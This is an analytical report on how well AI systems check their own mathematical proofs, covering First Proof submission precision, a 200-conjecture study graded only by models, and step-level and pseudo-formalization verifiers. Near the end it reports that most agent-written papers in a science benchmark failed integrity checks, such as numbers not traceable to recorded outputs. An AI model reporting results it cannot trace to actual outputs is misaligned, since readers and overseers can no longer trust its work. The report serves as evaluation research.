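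First Proof (2026) announced nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3. Jiang and colleagues give the counts for the other two systems, Anthropic's Siege and the academic harness MerLean. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) marks unsubmitted problems only for Siege, so the other four systems evidently submitted something for every problem.

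| System | Submitted | Declined | Accepted as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 7 | 70% |
| Siege | 5 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| MerLean | 10 | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A solution with small, easily corrected errors still counts as correct here. Some of the submissions that were not accepted may have been presented as partial, and those would not be failures of self-checking.

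Suppose, as a simplification, that every accepted proof earned one point and every other submission lost one. Submitting a proof would then raise the expected score only if the proof was more likely right than wrong. ProofCouncil would score 8, GPT-6 Astra 4, Siege 1, MerLean −2 and Humanize −10. Siege would finish ahead of MerLean despite having fewer correct proofs, because it made two wrong submissions and MerLean made six. MerLean and Humanize would have scored higher by submitting nothing. Either their internal checks missed most of the wrong proofs or their developers didn't use the checks to block submissions.

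Siege is thus the only system in the batch whose results show the effect of declining to submit a proof, and they show it only roughly. If all five proofs it held back were wrong, holding them back doubled its precision from 30% to 60%. Nobody graded those proofs, so some may have been right. At least one other system solved each of the five problems Siege declined, so none was beyond current systems. Even after this selection, two of the five proofs Siege submitted were wrong.

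ProofCouncil, a harness that combines GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved two more problems than Astra alone. Checking may explain part of this lead, but ProofCouncil also cost \$1,888, compared with \$36 for Astra, so the gain could come from many more attempts or from the other models' ideas. MerLean, also built on Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did when queried directly, so a harness can also make a strong model perform worse.

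With ten problems, ProofCouncil's precision of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to nearly 100%. The interval for Siege's five submissions runs from 15% to 95%. The problems and the scoring changed between batches, so combining the batches would not give a better estimate. The improvement from seven to nine correct solutions could reflect easier problems as well as a better system.

### Two hundred conjectures without expert graders

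First Proof's organisers choose problems that suit a test. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead selected 200 recent mathematics papers at random and drew one conjecture from each, after models had filtered out conjectures that seemed already settled. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and any still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro.

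The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which together cover 62.5% of the conjectures. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each resolution then reviewed it with access to the full paper. The reviewing copies accepted 84% of the resolutions, or about 105 of the 125. No expert checked the resolutions. Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews only for obvious problems, and say that real verification was outside the study's scope.

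The 84% is therefore an acceptance rate, not a precision. If the accepted resolutions were correct as often as Aletheia's approved Erdős answers, about 33 of the 105 would be right. At the 70% that GPT-6 Astra reached on First Proof, about 74 would be. The newer models make the higher figure more plausible, but neither rate can safely be assumed to hold for a different set of problems.

The acceptance rate rose with the strength of the model. The reviewer passed 80% to 85% of the resolutions from the first two rounds and all 17 from the third. GPT-6 Astra Pro may have made no mistakes on the conjectures that the other two models had failed to resolve. It may instead have failed to detect its own mistakes, or written proofs persuasive enough to be accepted by a reviewer with the same tendencies.

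Many of the resolutions again raise the question of what the conjecture was intended to claim. One supposed counterexample in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one point. The mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably assumed that such cases didn't count. Some responses noted that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and listed amendments that would rescue it. A reviewer that checks only whether the example contradicts the wording will pass all of these, and by that standard it would be right. A model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try.

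### Checking every step separately

Writing a good proof and grading one are different skills. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when grading olympiad proofs. Two groups have used First Proof solutions to test whether a stricter procedure brings a model's verdicts closer to the experts'.

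Sun's method splits a proof into single deductions and has a model write out each one in full. The model must list what each step uses from the proof itself, from the literature, and from background treated as trivial. A result from the literature needs a proof or a precise source, and its conditions must hold in this case. Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" or "flawed". The model must recheck any apparent flaw before confirming it. The proof passes only when every step is verified. It fails as soon as a flaw is confirmed, or after five rounds without progress.

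Sun tested this on 21 proofs from the first batch that experts had clearly judged valid or invalid, and ran each method three times. A proof counted as correctly rejected only if the method also located a real error. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Valid among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 78% |
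| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 79% |
| Codex 5.4 reads one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Step-level verification | 8 | 10 | 100% |

The step-level method accepted no flawed proofs, but it was no more accurate overall than reading one sentence at a time. Both classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, with the step-level method rejecting one more flawed proof and one more valid one. That makes it preferable when accepting a flawed proof is worse than rejecting a valid one, though a difference of one proof each way is weak evidence.

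The method rejected three valid proofs, all of which relied on an unstated convention. A proof of problem 10, for example, inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix. Specialists assume these entries are nonzero, but the stated definition allows zeros. The method applied the definition literally and stopped at that step. In the Erdős study, a literal reading led to correct proofs of unintended statements, so a verifier needs to account for a field's conventions as well as its logic.

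The method accepted none of the ten wrong proofs, but the test is too small to rule out a false acceptance rate as high as about 31%. Suppose the method were applied to the 200 graded Erdős answers, of which 137 were wrong, and accepted 73% of the correct proofs, as it did here. If its false acceptance rate were zero, every proof it accepted would be correct, but at 31% it would accept about 46 correct proofs and 42 wrong ones, a precision of 52%.

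Contamination is another concern, since the First Proof solutions and discussions about them are public. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with this material. He also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked in a single prompt to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. He suspects that the model had learned from the published answers. The wording of the request may also matter more than the elaborate procedure, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

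In Barkallah and colleagues' method, pseudo-formalization, a model first rewrites the proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it uses from other modules are correct. A last step separates serious errors from quibbles. The process can run several times, and an error found in any run counts.

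One of their examples shows why this helps. An early part of an olympiad solution proves that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition but has members of both signs. The change is easy to miss in a long proof, but easy to see once the module puts the earlier result next to the argument that uses it.

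A test against referees used 16 solutions from the second batch, 13 flawed and three correct, in which the referees had described 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors in a single run using the modules, compared with 54% when it read the proofs whole. Almost the same share of its objections matched a referee's, 77% with the modules and 76% without. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found to 71% with the modules and hardly changed it without them.

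The method still missed more than a quarter of the errors that experts had reported. It could miss one error and still reject the proof, because several of the flawed proofs had more than one. The set included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method would reject correct work. The researchers kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which excluded the borderline cases where a second opinion would be most useful. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, is also one of the paper's authors.

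Errors were much easier to find in competition mathematics. On 200 solutions to olympiad and university contest problems, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, with or without the modules. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, it found only about 60% of the known errors after the same number of runs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the research papers are longer and the model had to name the faulty lemma or theorem instead of marking numbered steps. But the gap is large enough to suggest that results on contest problems overstate how well a verifier will check research.

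In the First Proof test, the model also compared the theorem in the submission with the problem as set before looking for errors. This can catch an unacknowledged change to the problem in the solution, but it can't help if the problem as set already differs from what its author meant.

### Natural science

In natural science, there seems to be no comparable study in which a system used its own checks to choose which results to submit and experts then graded the whole selection. The closest parallel is Nie and colleagues' screening of unanswered Stack Exchange questions, but those questions were not confined to science. Experts can judge a proof by reading it, whereas a claim about nature may need a new experiment.

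In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents write a follow-up paper to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. They design the study, run the computations and submit the paper with their files. Nine agents produced 135 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of them met every requirement for research integrity, such as the requirement that numbers in the paper can be traced to recorded outputs. None of those 21 also met the requirements for completeness and scientific quality.

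GPT-6 Astra, not scientists, gave these verdicts, grading each paper four times. The benchmark's creators inspected 64 submissions by hand after an AI agent had gone through them, but they looked for three patterns of behaviour in the research process and did not judge whether the findings were true. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which covers open problems in the theoretical sciences, also uses models as judges. Four models independently record whether each submission solves the problem, makes partial progress or establishes nothing new. Different models often share mistakes, so even a unanimous verdict from such a panel would need checking against experts' judgments before it could be used as a measure of correctness.
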